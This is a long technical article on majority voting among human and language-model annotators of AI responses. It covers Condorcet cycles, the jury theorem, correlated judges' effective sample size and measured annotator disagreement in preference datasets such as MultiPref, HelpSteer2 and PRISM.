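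Gehrlein and Lepelley acknowledge in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* that impartial culture and similar models are often criticized. One might still use impartial culture as a worst case, since cycles should be rarer among people who partly agree than among people who rank at random. This offers some reassurance for three responses, but much less for eight, where the worst case would be 41.5%.

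A Condorcet winner can be less likely than under impartial culture. Sauermann proves that, for any number of responses and any odd number of annotators, a Condorcet winner is least likely when annotators draw independently from a small set of rotated rankings. With three responses, these are ABC, BCA and CAB, each drawn with probability 1/3. Three annotators then produce a cycle if they all draw different rankings, which happens with probability 2/9, or 22%. With 11 annotators, the probability of a cycle is about 63%.

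This refutes Gehrlein's claim that Condorcet winners are least likely when preferences are evenly balanced between every pair. In Sauermann's worst case, preferences are far from balanced, since two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Because the population itself has this cycle, a larger sample reproduces it more reliably.

Sauermann reports that Tsetlin and colleagues proved impartial culture is the worst case for three candidates when the population's own majorities don't form a cycle, and conjectured the same for more than three. So whether the table is pessimistic depends on why annotators disagree. If they make independent errors around a true ranking, as in the Mallows model, the population has no cycle and the table probably overstates the risk. If they belong to groups with different tastes, the table may understate it. The 11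 annotators in the running example submitted exactly the three rankings from Sauermann's worst case.

### Preferences along a single line

The best-known condition that rules out cycles is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the responses can be arranged along a line so that every annotator has a favourite and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction. Length might work this way. Some annotators like short answers and others long ones, but someone who likes a medium answer best will prefer a fairly long answer to a very long one. Annotators must agree on the order of the responses along the line, but they can disagree about the best length.

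With three responses, the condition means that nobody ranks the middle response last. Suppose B is in the middle and majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Everyone who puts A above B must rank the responses ABC, because B can't be last. These annotators are a majority, and they all put A above C, so C can't beat A. The same reasoning rules out the opposite cycle.

For longer lists and an odd number of annotators, we can line the annotators up by the position of their favourites and call the middle annotator's favourite M. More than half of the annotators have M or a response to its right as their favourite, and they all prefer M to any response on its left. The same holds in the other direction, so M is the Condorcet winner. If we remove M, the rankings of the remaining responses are still single-peaked, so we can find the next winner in the same way. Repeating this gives a complete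 order without cycles.

The 11-annotator profile fails the test because each response is some annotator's last choice, so none can be the middle one. In the example of the grieving user, the natural line is A–B–C, with the mixed reply between the religious and the secular one. Nine of the 11 annotators fit this line, but the other two submit CAB, which ranks the mixed reply last.

If those two annotators ranked the mixture second and submitted CBA instead, B would beat A by 6 to 5 and would beat C by 9 to 2. C would still beat A by 6 to 5, so the majorities would form the complete order BCA. If only one of them changed their ranking, A would still beat B by 6 to 5 and the cycle would remain.

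Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for the majorities to form a consistent order. If nine annotators submitted ABC, one BCA and one CAB, the profile wouldn't be single-peaked, but the majorities would still form the order ABC. In practice, one careless ranking can stop a whole profile from being single-peaked, but it usually leaves the majorities unchanged.

Whether responses fall along a line depends on how they differ. Black's condition is plausible for versions of an answer that differ only in length or caution. It is much less plausible when one response is more accurate, another is kinder and a third is easier to read. Annotators may then weigh these qualities differently, and each response could be someone's last choice.

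## When do more annotators help, and when do they make agreement less likely?

As more people judge the same responses, their majorities come closer to those of everyone who could have taken part. This helps if that full group would be right on each pair, but not if most of the group shares a mistake or its majorities form a cycle.

### One pair of responses

The main argument for larger panels is Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). Suppose one of two responses is better, and each annotator independently picks it with the same probability p. If p is above 1/2, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 as the panel grows (keeping the number of members odd to avoid ties). If p is below 1/2, that probability falls towards 0.

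| Annotators (n) | Majority correct, p = 0.6 | Majority correct, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding two annotators to an odd panel can change the majority verdict only if it was decided by a single vote. The new pair corrects a wrong verdict if both are right and spoils a correct one if both are wrong. If each annotator is right with probability p, corrections are p/(1 − p) times as common as spoiled verdicts, or 1.5 times as common at p = 0.6. At p = 0.4 the ratio is 2/3, so each added pair makes a wrong verdict more likely.

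Adding annotators improves the majority's accuracy slowly when the responses are nearly equal in quality. If each annotator picks the better response with probability p = 0.51, the majority of 101 annotators is correct only 58% of the time.

### From one pair to a complete order

Majority voting recovers the full true ranking only if the majority is right about every pair of responses. Even so, the number of annotators required grows slowly with the number of responses if the annotators follow the Mallows model, in which each one independently gives a noisy version of a single true ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, under this model, a number of annotators proportional to ln(m/ε) is enough for pairwise majorities to reproduce the true ranking of m responses with probability at least 1 − ε.

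The proof starts with one pair of responses. Let δ be the expected share of annotators who order the pair correctly minus the expected share who order it incorrectly. In the Mallows model, δ is at least (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) for every pair, however many responses there are. At φ = 1/3 this bound is 0.5, because annotators order neighbouring responses correctly 75% of the time and incorrectly 25% of the time.

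The next step uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent random numbers strays far from its expected value. The limit depends on the range of the numbers. Here each annotator contributes +1 or −1, a range of 2, but the published proof uses the version for a range of 1. With the correct range, the probability that a given pair lacks a correct majority is at most e^(−nδ²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any of them fails is at most that many times as large. It is therefore below ε if

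n ≥ (2/δ²) × ln(m(m − 1)/(2ε)).

For four responses, φ = 1/3 and ε = 0.05, this gives 8 × ln(120) ≈ 38.3, so 39 annotators suffice. The constant in the published proof would give 12, which is too few. With 12 annotators, each of the three pairs of neighbours lacks a correct majority 5.4% of the time, which already exceeds ε. The correction changes the constant but not the logarithmic growth, so the theorem still holds.

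Going from four responses to nine raises the number of annotators the formula requires only from 39 to 53. Noisier annotators raise it much more, to 154 for four responses at φ = 0.6.

These figures are conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case. Adding up the exact chances of failure for the six pairs shows that 17 annotators are enough for four responses at φ = 1/3. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that, for any method, the number of annotators needed grows at least logarithmically with the number of responses. If two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours, any single vote is at most 1/φ times as likely under one as under the other, so a few votes can't reliably distinguish them. For four responses at φ = 1/3, their inequality implies that every method needs at least four annotators.

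The logarithmic guarantee applies to rules that follow the pairwise majorities. For rules that award a different number of points for each position, the same paper proves only a weaker bound, which also grows with the square of the number of responses.

### Why complete rankings lose their majority

As the panel grows, the same annotators become less likely to give any complete ranking an absolute majority. With four responses at φ = 1/3, each annotator submits the true ranking with probability 35%. A panel of one always gives its member's ranking a majority. The true ranking has an absolute majority in about 28% of panels of 3, 15% of panels of 11 and 0.1% of panels of 101.

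In a small panel, a ranking that 35% of annotators would give can win more than half of the votes by chance. In a large panel, its share settles close to 35%, so majority agreement on a complete ranking disappears as the panel grows. The pairwise majorities from the same votes, however, become more accurate. They match the true order exactly in at least 89% of panels of 11 and almost always in panels of 101.

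More annotators can make a complete ranking more likely to win an absolute majority only if its expected share of the votes is above one half. With three responses at φ = 1/3, the true ranking's expected share is 52%, and its chance of an absolute majority rises from 53% with 3 annotators to 65% with 101.

### Cycles in larger panels

Adding annotators can make pairwise majorities less consistent. If annotators rank three responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle is 5.6% with 3 annotators, 6.9% with 5 and 8.0% with 11, and it approaches 8.8% as the panel grows. One annotator can't produce a cycle, because one person's ranking is always consistent. In a panel of three, each person's ranking still has a large influence on the result, but this influence shrinks as more annotators join.

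When annotators make independent errors around a true ranking, adding annotators instead makes a majority cycle less likely. For three responses at φ = 1/3, the probability of a cycle falls from 1.4% with 3 annotators to less than 0.3% with 11. The effect of adding annotators therefore depends on whether their rankings share an underlying order.

Panels with an even number of annotators can also produce ties. With random rankings of three responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner is 94% with three annotators, 44% with four and 93% with five. It drops with four because a response then needs three of the four votes to beat each rival. Caizergues and colleagues find the same alternation between odd and even panels in their calculations, and they show that the limit for very large panels is a good approximation for small odd ones.

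For very long lists, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls faster with list length when there are more annotators. Liu and colleagues found that it falls as 1/√m for three annotators, where m is the number of responses. The rate steepens to about m^(−2/3) with 5 annotators and m^(−5/6) with 11, and it approaches 1/m for large odd panels. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) gives the same exponents for random rankings.

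A rough calculation shows why it becomes less likely that any response avoids losing to every rival as the number of responses, m, grows. With three annotators, a rival beats a response if at least two annotators prefer the rival. To avoid losing to any rival, a response usually has to be in about the top 1/√m of all three rankings, which is the top tenth when there are 100 responses. A particular response has about a (1/√m)³ chance of this, and there are m responses, so the overall chance is about m × m^(−3/2), or 1/√m. With five annotators, a rival needs three supporters, so a response only has to be in about the top 1/∛m of each ranking. But it has to do this in all five rankings, so the overall chance is about m × m^(−5/3), or m^(−2/3).

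These exponents describe what happens when the number of responses, m, grows and the number of annotators stays fixed. If the list of responses is short and annotators are added instead, the chance of having no winner levels off (at 41.5% for eight responses ranked at random).

### When most annotators make the same mistake

The jury theorem's p = 0.4 column can apply even to annotators who are usually reliable, because they may still do worse than a coin toss on some comparisons. For example, most of them may prefer a long, confidently worded wrong answer to a short correct one.

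Suppose annotators are right with probability 0.75 on 80% of pairs and with probability 0.4 on the other 20%, where something misleads them. A single annotator is right 68% of the time. A majority of 11 is right 82% of the time, but a majority of 101 is right only 80% of the time. The panel of 11 is already right on nearly all the ordinary pairs, so adding annotators mostly makes the majority wrong on more of the misleading ones. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021), which studies how to compare classifiers with panels of human raters, likewise notes that larger panels aren't guaranteed to be more reliable, even when every item has a correct label.

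Comparing panels doesn't reveal a shared bias, because if 101 annotators have the same bias, a second panel of 101 who also share it will nearly always reproduce the first panel's wrong verdict. In an experiment reported in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), researchers gave a language model the same labelling task in several wordings and took the majority of its answers. For GPT-4o mini, an average measure of agreement rose from 0.71 with one wording to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. The paper warns that majority voting does not necessarily make the labels more correct. Giving one model ten wordings is closer to asking one annotator ten times than to asking ten annotators.

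A biased minority of annotators does less damage. *STABLEVAL* (2026) simulates annotators grading AI agents, with up to 40% of the annotators adversarial. Majority voting's score estimates became much less accurate, but all the methods tested still ordered the agents correctly more than 98.8% of the time. The order can survive because such errors lower every agent's score without necessarily changing which agent scores higher. In another set of simulations, where some annotators were strict and others lenient, majority voting also became less accurate and less stable than two methods that model annotators' reliability.

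### Annotators who aren't independent

Annotators can be right more often than not and still add little to one another's votes. If two annotators always make the same mistakes, the second vote contains no new information. Between this extreme and full independence, researchers often use the effective sample size,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two annotators' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For n equally variable votes, correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the average is only as precise as one taken over fewer independent votes. At ρ = 0 the effective size is n, and at ρ = 1 it is 1. If ρ stays the same as the panel grows, the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, for example, 11 annotators are worth 3.7 independent ones and 101 are worth 4.8.

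Most of the recent measurements concern language models acting as judges, which developers increasingly use alongside or instead of people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

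The nine models' majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates, allowing for some items being harder than others, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The correct labels were themselves human majority votes, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of sentences that divide people, but even so, using nine models gave almost no improvement over using the best one.

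A panel with a small effective size can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an effective size of about 2.6 for 21 model-prompt combinations that check product data, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge in it. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family contributed more than adding another prompt for the same model.

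More capable judges aren't necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models on pairs of responses with known preferred answers. The ten judges in their main panel, five smaller models each used with two prompt styles, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

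Yet a majority of those three was right 93.3% of the time on that dataset, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 models with an effective size of 3.8 independent judges. Effective size measures how much the votes repeat one another, so it doesn't predict how often the majority is right, which also depends on how good the judges are. Hossain and colleagues add that if errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can fall even while majority verdicts get worse.

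The more direct danger of adding annotators is false confidence in the result. In one test, ten judges each compared 100 pairs of responses, giving 1,000 votes. The result was statistically significant in 79% of resampled sets of pairs when all the votes were treated as independent, but in only 52% when each pair was treated as a single observation.

When judges depend on one another, some error can also remain no matter how many judges are added. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with yes-or-no questions in which every judge is better than chance. When the true answer is "yes", the judges influence or resemble one another so strongly that most of them give the same answer, which is sometimes wrong. If the majority is wrong on 20% of the "yes" questions, and half of all questions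 have the answer "yes", a vote that treats the judges as independent will still be wrong 10% of the time, even with infinitely many judges.

In this construction, a method that knows the pattern of dependence can avoid the error, because such lopsided votes occur only when the true answer is "yes", whichever side wins. The researchers also tested ten models on real tasks. Simple majority voting was right 80% of the time on whether a passage answers a question, 70% on whether a comment is toxic and 56% on whether a summary is accurate. Their method that models dependence was right 91%, 79% and 80% of the time. Kohli's experiments were less encouraging. Established ways of weighting judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through dependence, but they weight judges by individual reliability and don't model which judges err together.

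Adding voters can overcome errors even when the voters' mistakes are correlated. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, study voters who discuss the options before ranking them. Each conversation gives both participants the same noisy estimate of every option's quality, and each voter ranks the options by a weighted average of these estimates. Voters who have talked to each other therefore tend to make similar mistakes. For any network, the pairwise majorities still recover the true ranking with probability approaching 1 as the number of voters grows, provided that voters with many contacts don't rely too heavily on one conversation.

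This works because voters with few contacts share their errors with few others, while those with many contacts average out most of the noise and are usually right. The result holds even if some conversations are noisier than others, whereas the modal ranking can fail in that case. But it assumes that the estimates are correct on average. A misleading instruction in the annotation guidelines would break that assumption by pushing everyone in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the resulting error.

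### When groups want different things

If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a larger panel may have no error to correct. Among nine of the 11 annotators in the running example, five submit ABC and four submit BCA. ABC has an absolute majority, and the pairwise majorities also form the order ABC. Adding the other two annotators, who submit CAB, leaves ABC without an absolute majority and creates a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

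| What is counted | 9 annotators | 11 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking ABC | 5 of 9, a majority | 5 of 11, no majority |
| A against B | A, 5 to 4 | A, 7 to 4 |
| B against C | B, 9 to 0 | B, 9 to 2 |
| A against C | A, 5 to 4 | C, 6 to 5 |

None of the original nine annotators has changed their ranking. ABC loses its absolute majority because the threshold rises from five votes to six and neither newcomer submits ABC. The cycle appears because both newcomers rank C above A, which reverses A's one-vote lead over C. The newcomers also widen A's lead over B, but that doesn't prevent the cycle.

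Two other newcomers could have given the panel a consistent order, though not the order of the original nine. If both had submitted CBA, the majorities would have formed the order BCA. If both had submitted BCA, that ranking would have won an absolute majority of six votes.

Adding independent annotators reduces sampling error, the difference between a panel and the population it comes from. The typical sampling error in the share of annotators who prefer one response to another is at most 0.5/√n, or about 15 percentage points with 11 annotators and 5 points with 101. A larger panel reflects the population more accurately, but that population may be biased or divided, and its majorities may form a cycle.

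If the population consists of these three groups in the ratio 5:4:2, its majorities form the same cycle. A random panel reproduces this cycle 18% of the time with 3 annotators, 44% with 11, 82% with 101 and 99.8% with 1,001. Small panels appear to agree more only because they often give one group too many votes. For example, the CAB group makes up 18% of the population, but a random panel of nine has about a one in six chance of including none of its members.

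Keeping a panel small to preserve its majority would therefore hide the disagreement and leave the outcome to chance, since another nine people might have produced a different majority. Discounting the two newcomers' votes would be easier to justify if there were evidence that they had misread the responses.

### More annotators or more prompts?

Developers usually have a fixed budget, so more annotators per prompt means fewer prompts. Which is better depends on what they want to learn.

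Suppose the aim is to find out how much better one model is than another on average. With N prompts and n independent annotators for each, the variance of the average is

a/N + b/(N × n),

where a measures how much the difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt and b how much annotators vary on the same prompt. A fixed budget fixes the total number of judgments, N × n, and therefore the second term. Only the first term can shrink, and it does so by adding prompts. The evidence in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) fits this calculation. Studies with one rating for each document ranked the competing systems more consistently than studies with two ratings for each of half as many documents.

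*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. Its simulations, based on seven real datasets, suggest that with a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible. The results may differ because the studies measure different things. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology that tested thousands of ways to divide a budget. Many items with few raters each worked best for measuring how often a model matched the majority label, since extra raters seldom changed the most common answer. Comparing the whole spread of opinion worked best with fewer items and usually more than ten raters for each.

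The number of raters needed also rises when researchers account for annotators' habits, such as a tendency to be strict on every item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), tracking raters across items in the simulation raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one measure of error on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations.

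Using a single labeller for most comparisons, as InstructGPT did, was therefore a reasonable way to estimate average preferences across many prompts. But one ranking per prompt can't show whether people disagree about that prompt, and even a fairly large panel may be too small to identify a narrow majority reliably. In the 5 : 4 : 2 population, the cycle depends on 54.5% of people preferring C to A. It takes about 460 annotators on a single prompt to distinguish that share from an even split with 95% confidence.

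## How much do real annotators disagree, and do their majorities form cycles?

Even when comparing only two responses, annotators disagree on between a tenth and a half of all pairs, depending on what a study counts as disagreement. It is much less clear how often their majorities form cycles, because few datasets have several people ranking the same three or more responses.

### Disagreement about two responses

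Some of the best evidence comes from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, including pairs where one expert preferred a response and the other called it a tie.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, counting a pair only if the annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, the four annotators disagree on 39% of pairs in MultiPref. The figure is 24% for HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs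 with the most disagreement, so it overstated how much the annotators agreed.

In a smaller study, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic. Two annotators judged each pair.

| Dataset | Annotators per pair | What counts as disagreement | Share of pairs |
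|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (Jha) | 2 experts | Different verdicts, including a tie against a preference | 50% |
| MultiPref (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 4 | Different preferences, at least one more than slight | 39% |
| MultiPref (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 4 | Strong preferences on both sides | 11% |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 3–5 | Different preferences, at least one more than slight | 24% |
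| HelpSteer2 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 3–5 | Strong preferences on both sides | 15% |
| Anthropic pairs (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 2 | Different verdicts, including a tie against a preference | 41% |
| Anthropic pairs (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 2 | Opposite preferences | 19% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since four people have more chances to disagree than two. The pairs where annotators strongly prefer opposite responses are probably the most informative, because near-ties can't explain the disagreement. These pairs make up between a tenth and a seventh of the two larger datasets.

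### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also sorted disagreements by cause. They developed ten categories from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, and three of them then independently classified another 50 pairs from each. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
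| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and people differ on which length they prefer. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server and the other behaved like one, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

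Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses. Their classifications agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Many pairs of responses also differ in length, so a careless choice can look like a preference about length.

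One way to distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within a single annotator is to ask the same person again. Dsouza and Kovatchev had each annotator judge the same material at different times in two formats, once by choosing between two responses and once by rating each response separately. An annotator's ratings implied the same verdict as their direct choice 60% of the time, and two different annotators choosing directly agreed 59% of the time. However, annotators contradicted themselves outright less often (12%) than they contradicted each other (19%).

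If stable tastes explained most of the disagreement, people should agree with themselves much more than with others. Comparing the two is an imperfect test, because the format changed between the two occasions, and Dsouza and Kovatchev think the formats may measure somewhat different things. They also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so an annotator could have used a different standard each time. Only about a quarter of the most disputed items in one format were also among the most disputed in the other, which suggests that disagreement depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question, as well as on the responses.

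### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in PRISM, an existing dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found cases where an annotator had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

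They examined 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these, the content gave the annotator no real basis for an opinion, as with the greeting. In another 14, the annotator could reasonably have applied different standards on different occasions. For example, one person gave both 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These counts cover only ratings that changed substantially, so they don't show how often annotators lack an opinion in general.

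In PluriHarms, the second dataset, people rated how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so these inconsistencies don't cancel out the way random ones largely would in a big enough panel. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

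The majority on nearly one prompt in five depended on whether unstable ratings were counted, but the verdicts without those ratings aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a measure of consistency may favour strict annotators. Removing people also changes some narrow majorities by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model trained on their judgments.

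The researchers also found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency. A developer therefore can't easily screen for it in advance and would have to repeat some items to detect it.

### Why rankings of models can still agree

Two groups of annotators can disagree about many individual responses and still rank models in the same order. In MultiPref, Jha compared the two experts with the two crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and preferred opposite responses on 9.2%. But ranking the six models by how often their responses won gave the same order for both groups.

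The disagreements can cancel out because a model's win rate is an average over many prompts. Suppose the crowdworkers compare models X and Y on 1,000 prompts and prefer X on 550. The experts reverse 92 of these verdicts, 50 from X to Y and 42 from Y to X. X still wins on 542 prompts, so its win rate changes by less than one percentage point. If all 92 reversals had gone from X to Y, X would have won on only 458 prompts, fewer than Y. Averaging therefore hides disagreements only when they have little to do with which model wrote the response.

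Jha found the same pattern in human judgments from MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark. The benchmark's creators and recruited experts preferred opposite responses in 8.5% of 246 comparisons, but both groups ranked six models in the same order.

He warns against finding this very reassuring. Switching from one group to the other changed the models' win rates in MultiPref by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The two closest models were 0.8 points apart, and he estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When he repeatedly resampled the comparisons, the two groups' rankings differed in 28% of the samples. He estimates that if ten models fell within the same range of win rates, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places, and that with twenty models the chance would be nearly 100%.

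The measured disagreement also depends on how one breaks ties within a group of two. If a split group counts as a tie, the groups prefer opposite responses on 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs. Jha's main ranking instead resolves splits in favour of the first response, which raises the figure to 29.8%. Both rules rank the models in the same order, but another rule he tried changed the positions of four of the six.

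None of this helps someone who needs to rank several responses to one prompt. Without an average over thousands of prompts, a reversed verdict on a single pair can change the result. Reward models also learn from individual comparisons. Jha suspects that the choice of annotators affects them too, but he didn't train one to find out.

### Accepting more than one response

Rankings without ties may also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking participants to mark each response as acceptable or not. Three Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted two or more responses.

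The study had only 20 participants, and Chua and colleagues don't claim that it represents Malaysia. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval. The observed 79% is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it might seem, and mainly shows that participants were willing to accept most responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had considered the alternatives. For example, two of three participants accepted a response about solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle against career obligations, although all three had accepted a more practical answer.

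Because participants were willing to accept several responses, a vote for a single winner can make a widely accepted response look unpopular. Position C, one of the three response positions, won on only 14 of the 107 prompts but had majority approval on 73. Some of that gap comes from breaking ties, since 44 prompts had no single most-accepted response.

Approvals can't show whether majorities form a cycle, because they don't show how a person would order two responses that they accept. If we assume that the person is indifferent between them, a cycle is impossible, because the response that more people accept always wins the pairwise vote.

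Different assumptions about voters' preferences can produce different majority results from the same ballots. *On the model dependence of majority preference relations* (Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley, 2002) gives an example with 65 approval ballots. If voters are indifferent between the options they approve, A is the Condorcet winner. If they instead have complete rankings and approve the top few options, A ties with both of its rivals.

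### Cycles within a single judge

Some published figures count cycles within a single judge's preferences rather than the majority's. A judge who compares responses two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can't happen if the judge ranks them instead.

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found such cycles in the judgments of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model compared ten responses to each problem in two benchmarks. Its preferences contained a cycle for 64% of the problems in HumanEval, which tests programming, and 38% of those in MATH.

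These percentages count every problem with at least one cycle, which makes the judge look less consistent than it may be. Ten responses form 45 pairs. If a judge follows one ranking on 44 of them and reverses one pair chosen at random, the error creates a cycle unless the two responses are adjacent in the ranking. A single error therefore creates a cycle 80% of the time. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would almost always produce a cycle.

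Counting the contradictions is therefore more informative than only noting whether there are any. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a count that Kendall and Smith introduced for this purpose. Among any three responses, either one beats both of the others or the three form a cycle. If response i beats sᵢ others, it beats both of the others in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 sets of three. The number of cycles of three among m responses is therefore

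m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The formula also works for pairwise majorities. In the running example with 11 annotators, each of the three responses beats exactly one other, so the sum is zero and the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 cycle.

The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the count to its largest possible value. It is 1 for a judge with no cycles and 0 for a judge with as many as possible. Ten responses can have at most 40 cycles of three, so a judge with one such cycle scores 0.975, whereas Hu and colleagues' measure would only count that problem as having a cycle.

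A judge can be consistent within a run and still give unreliable rankings. Pokharel and colleagues had versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek compare people who needed housing support or emergency medical care. Llama's comparisons had the fewest contradictions within a run, but Qwen's final rankings changed least from one run to the next. In principle, a judge could use a new arbitrary order in every run, and its rankings would be worthless even though its comparisons never formed a cycle.

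Pokharel and colleagues reviewed other recent studies and report that such contradictions are common among language-model judges and more frequent in weaker ones. One of those studies found more contradictions when the items were close in quality. This could help explain the results for HumanEval and MATH, where several of the ten responses to a problem may be equally correct.

Neither the figures for GPT-4o nor these findings show how often majorities of people form cycles. Such cycles can occur even when every annotator is consistent. If annotators judge separate pairs instead of submitting rankings, a cycle could come from disagreement between annotators or from contradictions within individual annotators' judgments. Researchers would have to check each person's comparisons to tell which.

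### Cycles between people

No one appears to have published a count of majority cycles in people's rankings of language-model responses. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can't be used to count them, because they have only two responses per prompt and a cycle needs at least three.

Elections provide the closest substitute for annotator data. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner. In a set of 22,309 internet polls, only 73.6% had one. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as a real example of a cycle in political preferences.

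An election may have no option that beats all the others because the majorities form a cycle or because some options tie. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates these cases in a large and varied collection that includes sports results and city rankings treated as elections. In 86% of the elections, one option beat all the others. In another 8%, some option never lost but tied at least once. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least one other, which is possible only if there is a cycle. That share was about 35% among the city rankings. These figures don't count cycles that occur only among weaker options.

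It is hard to say whether annotators would produce more cycles than American voters. Political candidates often fall roughly along a line from left to right, which makes cycles less likely. The causes of disagreement in MultiPref suggest that responses often don't fall along a single line, because annotators care about several qualities at once, such as length, format and accuracy. Annotation panels are also far smaller than electorates, so chance has more influence on their majorities. But annotators often share a standard, such as factual accuracy, that makes one response clearly better than another. The internet polls and city rankings at least show that the very low rate in American elections doesn't hold everywhere.

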